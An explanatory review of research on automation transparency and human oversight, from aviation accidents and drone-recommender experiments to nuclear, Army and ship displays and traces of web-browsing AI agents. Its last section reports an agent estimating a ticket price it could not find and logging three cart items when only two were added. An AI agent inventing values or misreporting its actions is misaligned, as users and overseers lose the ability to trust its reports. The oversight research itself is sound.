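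In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting certification. In return, it required another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to switch off false stall and overspeed warnings across the MAX family. Airlines must add both to existing aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. Switching off a false stall warning stops the control column shaking, so the pilot will at least have less noise and distraction while working out what is wrong.

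### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas 32, an Airbus A380, blew apart minutes after the aircraft left Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics, and dozens of messages appeared on the central warning display. Australian investigators found that the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures. They landed safely with all 469 people aboard, almost two hours after takeoff.

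The A380's warning system ranks failures and shows the steps for dealing with each one, so the crew does not have to search through a handbook as the Lion Air first officer did. But when it displayed an instruction to transfer fuel between tanks, the pilots decided not to, because they did not know whether the damaged fuel system could do it safely. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described asking what still worked instead of tracking everything that had failed.

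The Qantas crew also had advantages that no display could provide. Five pilots were in the cockpit, they had heard the engine fail, and the aircraft was stable enough for them to circle while they worked. On the 737 MAX, MCAS repeatedly interrupted the pilots' attempts to diagnose the problem.

An earlier accident shows how much these advantages mattered. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with a similar warning system, lost control of the aircraft over the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators, whose findings the NTSB cites, concluded that the series of messages did not help the pilots diagnose the blockage quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure.

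## Drone-assignment experiments on showing automation's reasoning

Accident investigators can only see how a crew performed with the display it had, but experimenters can change the display and keep everything else the same. Since the mid-2010s, many experimenters have used tasks in which a computer recommends a plan for uncrewed vehicles and a person accepts or rejects it. A group at the University of Western Australia has run one version of this task many times, mostly varying how much of the computer's reasoning appears on the screen.

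### The task and the SAT model

In each mission, the participant chooses which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles may fly, drive or sail. Each has three scores, for how long it will take, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower scores are better, and the mission gives each score a weight. Conditions such as rain on a vehicle's path change its scores. A program called the Recommender does the same calculation and presents its choice as Plan A. The participant can accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B.

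Suppose travel time counts for 80 per cent of a mission. The first vehicle scores 20 for time and the second scores 24, but rain on the first vehicle's path adds 8, so the second is the better choice. If the Recommender doesn't account for the rain, it will recommend the first vehicle. The participant can catch this mistake because the map shows the rain.

Most designers of these displays have followed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It sorts what a display can show into three levels: the automation's goals and intentions (Level 1), its reasoning (Level 2) and the outcomes it projects (Level 3). The levels are cumulative, so a Level 3 display also includes the first two. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces the model partly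 to the three parts of situation awareness (perception, understanding and projection).

In the drone task, the basic display shows only how much weight the Recommender gives each score. The fuller display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, with bar charts of how it reached that rating. A symbol above a bar marks each condition the Recommender took into account, with the amount that condition added or subtracted. In the example, the first vehicle's bar would read 20, with no rain symbol above it.

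### More accurate choices, but no more errors caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave this task to 131 undergraduates. Each completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the fuller one, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time, and the students knew it was only "reasonably reliable".

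| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All of these differences were statistically reliable except the one for wrong advice. More information made the students faster and slightly reduced their workload, contrary to the worry that it would burden them. They also made about four more correct choices in every 100 missions, almost all by accepting good advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice.

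With the basic display, participants chose correctly on roughly 83 per cent of missions, about the same as in their 20 practice missions without advice. The comparison is rough because practice came first, but it suggests that the advice alone did little to improve their accuracy.

The fuller display didn't help students catch more of the Recommender's mistakes, possibly because the mistakes were hard to notice on it. When the Recommender missed a condition, the sign was a missing symbol, and pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had been slow to notice a marker that disappeared. When it miscalculated, the display showed a wrong number that looked like any other, so the student had to compare it with the map to find the error.

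Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the group's experiments with this task and found the same pattern. The fuller display led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster and report less workload. It did not reliably lead them to reject more wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the advice.

Other versions of the task have produced both better and worse results. In one study, participants got better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In another, cited by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling good advice from bad.

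### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists analyse yes-or-no judgements like these with signal detection theory, which separates a display's effect on sensitivity from its effect on bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell correct advice from wrong advice. Bias is how readily the person agrees with advice, whether or not it is correct. Researchers calculate both from H, the share of correct advice the person accepts, and F, the share of wrong advice the person accepts.

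`d′ = z(H) − z(F)`

`c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2`

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is bias. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell good advice from bad. A negative c means the person leans towards agreeing.

Suppose an overseer receives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. With the old display, the overseer accepts 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With a new display, the overseer accepts 72 of the right ones and still 8 of the wrong ones.

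| Display | H | F | d′ | c | Wrong recommendations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 12 of 20 |
| New | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.54 | −0.51 | 12 of 20 |

Sensitivity has risen by 40 per cent and the overseer no longer rejects eight good recommendations, but the overseer catches no more mistakes. This is a real improvement, but it would disappoint someone who hired the overseer to catch failures. The students' results followed the same pattern. Their average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, while c moved from −0.25 to −0.39.

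A bias towards agreement is not necessarily a fault. If most advice is right, a person who is unsure should usually accept it. The best value of c depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs:

`best c = ln((share wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (share right × cost of rejecting right advice)) / d′`

If the advice is right 75 per cent of the time, both kinds of error are equally serious and d′ is 2.15, the best c is about −0.51. By this standard, the students agreed with the advice slightly too rarely, even with the fuller display. This fits a broader finding that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants, as summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025).

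If accepting a bad plan is instead three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best c is zero, and the students agreed too readily. The ratio could be much higher for an agent about to delete a company's customer records, since an unnecessary refusal wastes a few minutes and a wrong approval could lose the data. A display that increases agreement equally in two jobs could therefore improve decisions in one and worsen them in the other.

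### Confidence labels

About half of the 131 students also saw how confident the Recommender was in each piece of advice. The labels accurately indicated the chance that the advice was right, which was 90 per cent for "highly confident" and 60 per cent for "somewhat confident". Each label appeared on half the missions. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft expected a low-confidence label to prompt students to examine the reasoning when it was most likely to contain a mistake.

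Students with the labels did no better overall, on any measure, than students without them. But the results on the two kinds of mission show that students with the labels did pay attention to them.

| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

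The labels changed how readily the students agreed with the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. When the Recommender gave wrong advice with high confidence, students accepted it more than a third of the time. The fuller display did not reliably reduce this effect, so there was no sign that the labels and the reasoning worked better together.

These labels could not have helped much in any case. Advice with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth accepting if the person has no other information, so neither label alone was a reason to reject the advice. The formula for the best c, applied to each label separately, implies that someone with a d′ of 2 who adjusted c perfectly would make only about 1.5 more correct choices in every 100 missions than someone without labels.

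More informative labels worked better in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft discuss. Pilots used an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. When the aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting its advice was usually correct. Pilots who saw its confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, some of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

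Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence estimates in a different task. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, helped by an aid that was about 87 per cent reliable. The estimates did not help there either. In a companion experiment, the researchers told students in advance what the aid took into account, including the rule that one ship should normally pass behind the other. These students followed the aid more and kept the ships further apart than students in an earlier study. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment, partly because the aid's method had also changed to include that rule.

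### Time, attention and reminders to check

Students in the main experiment had no other task. Overseers often have less time and more competing work, so the group tested whether showing the reasoning makes up for this. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter limit made them less accurate and raised their workload. The fuller display improved accuracy, but it did not offset the effects of the shorter limit. The group found similar results when participants had to do a second task at the same time.

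People also differ in how much they gain from the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) measured participants' ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. Showing more reasoning improved accuracy only for participants with more of this ability. An average improvement can therefore hide a group of users whom the display does not help.

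More reliable automation gives people less reason to check it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared a more reliable Recommender with a less reliable one. People tended to accept more of the wrong advice from the more reliable system, and showing more of its reasoning did not correct this. This is a problem for oversight because developers will keep making their systems more reliable, and people will be least prepared to look for the mistakes that remain.

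In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust in the system was poorly calibrated received a message to take their time and check the display, but this did not improve their accuracy either.

### Information without a recommendation

Some researchers blame the recommendation itself, arguing that people who are given an answer have little reason to work through the information behind it. They think designers should instead show the information and let people reach their own conclusions.

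In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students. Each student completed one set of missions with an automated system's recommendations and one without. One group saw no extra information, one saw the final scores the system had calculated, and one also saw how it had calculated them. The system sometimes made mistakes in these calculations. After each choice, students who saw the extra information also judged whether it was accurate.

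Removing the recommendations made the students less accurate overall. They chose the right vehicle on 85 per cent of missions without recommendations and 89 per cent with them. They examined the information slightly better without recommendations, correctly judging its accuracy on 94 per cent of missions instead of 93. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. This result is tentative, because the benefit was not reliably larger with recommendations than without them.

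The high scores for judging accuracy suggest that students could spot most of the system's mistakes when they had to judge its reasoning, although they also had up to 60 seconds for each mission. Requiring a judgement may work better than reminding people to be careful, since they can ignore a reminder. The experiment did not test this directly, because every student with extra information had to give a judgement.

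Showing the automation's reasoning also did not save time compared with showing no extra information. Students took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. The full calculation was faster than the final scores, probably because students could match its symbols against the map without redoing the sums. Some of the extra time in both groups may have come from having to judge the information.

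### Reasoning on request

Tatasciore and colleagues also tried letting people decide when to see the reasoning. They expected people to study the information more closely if they had asked for it. In the first of two experiments, 73 students previewed each mission, rated its difficulty and then chose the basic or the fuller display. In the second, 88 students started with the basic display and could click to see the rest.

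Students chose the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. They did not have to pay or wait for it. Across the two experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it, and 16 chose it every time. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time.

In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display more often for missions they had rated as difficult. That seems sensible, although a mission that looks easy can still come with bad advice. Students knew that mistakes on high-risk missions would cost them more of their bonus, but they chose the fuller display on 40 per cent of those missions and 37 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

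These experiments are a weaker test of letting people choose when to see automation's reasoning than they seem, because the fuller display did not significantly improve students' sensitivity even when they had it all the time. The choice therefore had little benefit to add to. The researchers also could not tell whether opening the display helped, since students probably opened it on the harder missions. The low rate of use is the firmer result, and it suggests that many people will not look at an agent's reasoning if they have to press a button to see it.

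### Reviews and meta-analyses

The drone task is one narrow setting, in which students oversee the automation and have a mistake to find every few missions. Researchers have combined results from different tasks to find out whether the benefits hold more widely, but they disagree about what the results show.

The most favourable narrative review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They searched three databases and kept 17 experiments on safety-critical work, about half of them military. In six experiments, participants responded to proposals. In five, they supervised automation and stepped in when needed, and in the other six they only watched it. They found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, for people who respond to proposals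 or supervise. Only two of the experiments found higher workload.

That conclusion doesn't cover people who only watch, and the results for them were less encouraging. Van de Merwe and colleagues also caution that 12 of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the job, and results with professional operators have sometimes been the opposite.

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of effects across experiments and estimates how much they vary, whereas a narrative review mostly counts which experiments found an effect. Pharmer and colleagues, who include Wickens, report the results of a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens. Transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

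The last result matters for interpreting the first, because when automation is usually right, people who depend on it more will usually be more accurate, even if they catch no more of its mistakes. A large gain in accuracy is therefore compatible with what happened in the drone task. An overseer would want to know separately how showing the reasoning affects people's responses to wrong advice, which an overall accuracy score does not show.

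In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten studies with conflicting results can leave too much uncertainty to rule out a real benefit or some harm. A summary of her talk to TorCHI, a Toronto group for human–computer interaction, goes further, describing "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". Rajabiyazdi also tested advice from a machine-learning system for maintaining equipment and found no evidence that showing a rationale helped people use the advice well. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

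The two meta-analyses may conflict less than they appear to. Sargent and colleagues counted several different things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how the automation works, so their average covers a broad category. Rajabiyazdi's main concern is that the effect varies too much for an average to predict the next case. The pooled drone experiments fit both views, since the benefit was fairly consistent when the task and the display stayed nearly the same. They are good evidence about that display, but much weaker evidence that another team's display of reasoning would help in a different job.

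### Criticism of the SAT model

A good design model would reduce this uncertainty by telling designers what to show. Eight of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used the SAT model, but Skraaning and colleagues argue that nobody has shown it to be valid. Their first objection is that designers interpret it inconsistently. Designers assign the same kind of information to different levels in different displays, and sometimes within one display. Even researchers at the laboratory that created the model are sometimes inconsistent with one another. Two experiments that test "Level 2" may therefore be testing different things.

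The drone experiments also use the level labels inconsistently. The 2024 experiment classed information about how the Recommender made its calculations as Level 2. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, Level 2 showed the final scores and Level 3 showed how the system calculated them. Both classifications are defensible, because the calculation is part of the system's reasoning and also projects how conditions will affect the vehicles. But a designer who reads that "Level 3" saved time would not know which information to display.

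Skraaning and colleagues also find that the results do not follow the model's predictions very well. Performance did not consistently improve from one level to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and few studies had measured situation awareness, even though the model takes its structure from that concept. They add that a condition without any transparency information would have made the test more thorough.

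Bhaskara's earlier review of five studies found a similar problem at the highest levels of transparency. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding more made it worse. In one experiment, showing an agent's reasoning and predictions improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed how uncertain the agent was. Bhaskara suggests that the extra information may have overwhelmed people. The SAT model helps designers list what they could show, but it has no rule for deciding how much to show.

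## Nuclear operators and Army aviators: displays of an automated agent's state

The students in the drone experiments judged one recommendation at a time, usually with no other task. Professionals who supervise automation also have to watch whatever it controls, such as a reactor, an aircraft or a ship. Researchers have tested displays of the automation's state on nuclear operators, Army pilots and ship navigators, with mixed results.

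### Automatic devices inside a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant contains many automatic devices, each handling a small part of it. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes five kinds. Controllers regulate variables such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep variables within their operating range, and protections do the same for variables critical to safety. Interlocks block actions when they would be dangerous, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

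These devices can confuse operators who cannot see them at work. For example, if an interlock keeps a pump from starting, an operator might think the pump is broken. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested whether more informative displays help. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which model a whole plant.

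In the first two experiments, the crews operated the plant and responded to faults while the devices worked in the background. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the new displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. Separate screens gave more detail about controllers and programs, and the system also reported the automation's activity in words. In the second experiment, some of these messages included the cause of an equipment failure, while others only named what had failed.

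The third experiment tested displays for an agent that carried out procedures for the whole plant. The table compares crews with and without the new displays.

| Measure | Component displays (experiments 1 and 2) | Agent screens (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting abnormal plant readings | Better | Worse |
| Checking system information | Better | Worse |
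| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in experiment 1, better in experiment 2 | No difference |

The component displays improved both how crews performed and how they felt about the work, and the participants were professionals doing something close to their real job. The evidence on situation awareness is weaker because the crews rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that such ratings partly measure confidence. Still, the ratings improved only when the messages explained why equipment had failed, which an operator would otherwise have to work out. The review gives only the direction of these effects, so it doesn't show whether crews responded to a fault a few seconds or several minutes sooner.

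### An agent that starts the reactor

The agent in the third experiment was a program that followed set procedures, not a learned system. *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), the record of a Norwegian meeting on human factors, reproduces slides by Jamieson that appear to describe the same experiment. The agent's job was to take the reactor from a cold start to 50 per cent power. If it met a problem, such as a fault in the seal steam, it paused and held the plant in its current state until an operator dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

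The crews got two extra screens. One showed the agent's status, its planned activities, the steps of its current action, and any alarms. The other divided the start-up procedure into sectors to show how much was complete, and had controls for switching the agent on and off. Without these screens, operators had to infer the agent's progress from the plant's readings.

The screens thus showed much of the agent's task state, including its goal, its plan and its current step. The operators generally liked the screens, saying they gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen next. Their trust in the automation also rose, but they noticed fewer abnormal readings and did fewer checks. A developer who had only asked operators for their opinions would probably have judged the screens a success.

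### Why the agent's screens did not help

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been unable to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but crews did better with the component displays, which also included some separate screens. If placement was the problem, it was probably because most information about the agent was on its own screens, whereas much of the component information appeared where operators were already looking.

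The rise in trust may also have contributed. The agent did some basic monitoring of the plant and stopped when it met a problem, so an operator who could see it working steadily through its plan had some reason to leave the checking to it. This would explain why checks fell while workload stayed the same. Similarly, in the drone experiments, showing students more of the reasoning made them more inclined to agree with the advice.

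Another possibility is that the agent, rather than its screens, made the operators less watchful. Jamieson's slides describe the experiment as comparing crews with and without the agent, whereas the review describes it as comparing crews with and without the screens. If the slides are right, the experiment is weaker evidence about displays. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for signs that automation made operators less watchful in data from a 2009 experiment, in which automation performed the same kind of start-up. They found 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of the plant's state, but after experts examined these, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. A search for extreme cases could still miss a modest drop in how many abnormal readings operators noticed.

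The 2009 experiment was also complicated because the researchers varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios as well as the transparency of the automation. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. With more practice, they might have learned when the agent's screens were worth looking at.

Low statistical power could explain the missing benefits, because licensed crews are hard to recruit and small experiments often miss real effects. One of the earlier experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed found that automating more of a procedure had no effect on how people handled failures, but its statistics imply that it had only about six participants. Low power explains the drop in detection less well, because detection got worse rather than staying the same. The drop could still be due to chance, as the researchers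 used several measures.

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for the harm done by hidden component-level automation, but they warn developers not to assume that it also works for agents. MCAS would count as component-level automation, since it moved one part of the aircraft without notifying the pilots.

The operators' complaints suggest that the screens also gave them too little help in directing the agent. They were unsure what they were supposed to do when it paused, and they wanted more control over it. The slides in Johnsen's record contrast two ways of thinking about automation. One treats it as a machine that people can't see into, so the designer should make it visible. The other treats it as an agent that works in isolation, so the designer should let people direct it. The screens did much more to make the agent visible than to let operators direct it.

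### Army pilots and an assistant that takes over tasks

A US Army experiment varied both how much pilots could see and how much control they had. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report dated November 2025, tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots worked at a desktop simulation with four tasks to do at once:

- pressing a button when a warning light came on, within five seconds
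- listening for their call sign on the radio and changing frequencies as instructed
- using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target
- pumping fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level

An automated assistant could take over any of these tasks. Its target score was about 80 per cent on most of them, roughly what a novice would achieve, so handing over everything was not always a good idea. The assistant helped based on an estimate of the pilot's workload. This estimate came from a computer model that assigned a workload score to each combination of tasks, not from measurements of the pilot's body or behaviour.

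The assistant picked a task to take over when the estimate rose above an upper limit, and one to give back when it fell below a lower limit. In voluntary handoffs, the assistant suggested the change by turning an on-screen switch red or green, and the pilot decided. In forced handoffs, the assistant moved the task itself and the pilot could not refuse.

The "transparent" display added a panel on the right of the screen. It showed the pilot's estimated workload over the last ten seconds, a projection for the next five, and the limits at which the assistant would act. It also gave the pilot some control over how the assistant made decisions. The "opaque" display left out the panel but kept the switches for the four tasks. So the experiment compared handoffs with and without an explanation. The panel did not explain how the assistant was doing the tasks it had taken over. Other signals provided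 some of this information. For example, pilots heard static if the assistant tuned the radio to the wrong channel.

Each pilot completed a ten-minute session with every combination of display and handoff. The simulation froze at intervals to test the pilots' situation awareness.

### What the Army results show about the panel

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload (p = .002, effect size .35) and that pilots without it had better comprehension and projection, the second and third parts of situation awareness (p = .005, effect size .29). The effect size is roughly the share of the variation in scores that the display accounts for, so these would be large effects. But the averages in the same report support these conclusions only in part.

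| Measure | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, rated after each session (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

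The pilots' workload ratings did not reliably differ between the displays, whether given after each session (p = .765) or every 30 seconds during the task (p = .563). Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score reliably differed, and according to the table, both were better with the panel.

The report describes these two results the opposite way, as evidence that the panel made pilots worse at multitasking and monitoring. The confusion may have arisen because Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of every performance score, turning an efficiency of 0.83 into −0.83, so that a higher number would mean more workload. Either the printed averages or the conclusion about workload must be wrong. The overall workload result can't show which, because its statistical method combines the ten measures into components whose direction is arbitrary.

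The projection results have a similar problem. The report's summary says projection was better without the panel, but the averages are much higher with it, and the conclusion says that transparency supported projection. At least one projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with predicting what the assistant would do.

Pilots' comprehension was consistently lower with the panel, and most of the drop came when handoffs were forced. The eye-tracking data also suggest that the panel took some attention, because pilots looked back at the joystick and fuel tasks less often when it was there. However, their scores on those tasks did not reliably change.

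The figures are decent evidence that an extra panel can draw attention away from other tasks and reduce some kinds of understanding, but poor evidence that it raised workload. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such information by default in demanding phases of flight and offering it on demand or in training. That may be good advice, but this experiment doesn't establish it. Pilots might also leave an on-demand display closed, as the students in the drone experiments usually did.

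### Voluntary and forced handoffs

The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. When pilots approved each handoff, their comprehension averaged about 0.84, compared with 0.64 when the assistant moved tasks by itself, and they scored much higher on the radio task. Part of the gain in comprehension may be memory, because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who has just approved a handoff is more likely to remember it. But knowing which tasks are automated is also useful to a supervisor, and an indirect mode change leaves the pilot without that knowledge.

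However, pilots scored lower on questions about the current state of the display, such as which warning lights were on, when handoffs were voluntary. They may have missed some of these details while considering the assistant's suggestions.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs increased trust (p = .002, effect size .34). However, the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not reliably differ. Pilots did spend less time looking at the fuel task while the assistant was running it when handoffs were voluntary, but this was the only measure that reliably differed, and it barely did. Vogl and colleagues count this as well-placed trust. Less watching could also be a problem for someone whose job is to catch the assistant's mistakes, and the experiment did not test whether these pilots missed more of them.

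The report lists four limitations. Its sample of 24 "constrains statistical power and limits generalizability". The experiment tested only two levels of transparency, although transparency is a continuum, and trust may develop over a longer period than the experiment covered. The simulation also "does not fully replicate the complexity, stress, or stakes of operational aviation missions".

### Ship navigators

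Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 professional navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* and found that more transparency improved situation awareness without adding to workload. The navigators had to interpret what an autonomous ship-steering system was doing to avoid collisions and running aground in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

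Complex traffic generally made the navigators' work harder, whatever the display. But with more transparency, they understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. This is encouraging, since a supervisor probably needs the most help in complex situations.

When the display showed the system's reasoning, navigators also took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it planned to do. The researchers therefore advise caution about using such displays when time is short. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, summarises the experiment as finding effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on workload. The slowdown was one of the effects on performance.

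The thesis also describes a design process that may help explain why the display worked. The researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use to avoid collisions, then developed the design in workshops with five. The Army panel, in contrast, displayed a workload score from a computer model, which pilots don't normally use to fly.

### Competing tasks, separate panels and time

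The navigators' only job in the experiment was to interpret the system, so reading its reasoning took no time from other work. The Army pilots had up to four tasks, one with a five-second limit, and the nuclear operators had to monitor a plant. This difference could explain why the navigators gained from a fuller display while the nuclear operators noticed less. For the same reason, the navigators' result may not hold for an officer who is keeping a lookout, answering the radio and supervising the system at once.

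The experiments also tested knowledge of different things. The navigators' display was about the system, and their understanding of the system improved. The nuclear operators had to notice abnormal readings in the plant, but their extra screens mostly showed the agent's progress through its procedure. Someone can follow an agent's plan closely and still miss that the plan is not working. Component displays largely avoid this problem, because the state of a valve's controller is also information about the valve. An agent's plan is further removed from the equipment, so the overseer has to monitor both and compare them.

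Extra information seems to save time when it replaces work people would otherwise have to do. A message explaining why a pump has stopped spares the crew from diagnosing the fault, and the bar charts in the drone task saved students some of the arithmetic. For the navigators, the reasoning was one more thing to read before they could say what the ship was about to do. That delay of a few seconds may be harmless when two ships are still far apart, but could be too long for a pilot close to the ground.

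Separate panels probably make both problems worse, but none of these experiments isolates their effect. Between their second and third experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson changed the automation, the operators' task and the displays. A better test would give every crew the same agent and the same information about it, but show that information to some crews on a separate screen and to others next to the equipment involved. For example, a notice that the agent is about to open a valve would appear beside that valve.

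## Step-by-step traces of AI agents' work

The nuclear start-up agent followed a procedure that people had written in advance, so designers knew which steps its screens would have to show. An agent built on a language model works out its own steps, and its user learns about them from a trace. Unlike a reactor crew, which watches the plant continuously, the user often does something else while the agent works and comes back to judge the result.

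### What the user sees

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, produces a fairly typical trace. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. As it works, the interface adds a line of text giving each action and the reason for it, and a summary of each group of actions. The user can also watch the agent's browser live or go through screenshots in a view next to the text. The run ends with a summary and a final answer. A coding agent's trace contains more commands, file changes and test results, and usually ends with a report on the work.

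In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch mistakes with this trace and several alternatives. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who already knew how to use agents.

In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: order a Hawaiian pizza, list a website's tuna appetizer recipes, and calculate how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

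In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

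In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something in the answer looked wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but an estimated ticket price looks much like a real one, so the user has no reason to check the trace.

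### Showing the process or the outcome

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement met. Participants judged three finished tasks with each display, two of which had wrong answers. The full trace was always available.

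| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People caught the fewest mistakes with the flowchart, the display that focused most on the process. This evidence is only suggestive, because each display came with its own tasks and some may have been harder than others. But participants' explanations are consistent with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable or that they would have done something similar.

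The aquarium task shows why this reasoning fails. A good plan is to look up the price of the passes, look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and subtract. The agent's plan can match this exactly even if the agent invents one of the ticket prices. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the prices or made one up, and the later steps use the invented number without any further mistake. Checking the plan or the arithmetic will not reveal the error. In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations, but missed an error elsewhere.

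Showing each step in more detail brings back the long trace that people struggled to read, but leaving out the process also has drawbacks. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One complained that the context was "very torn apart". On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

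### A new interface and its effect sizes

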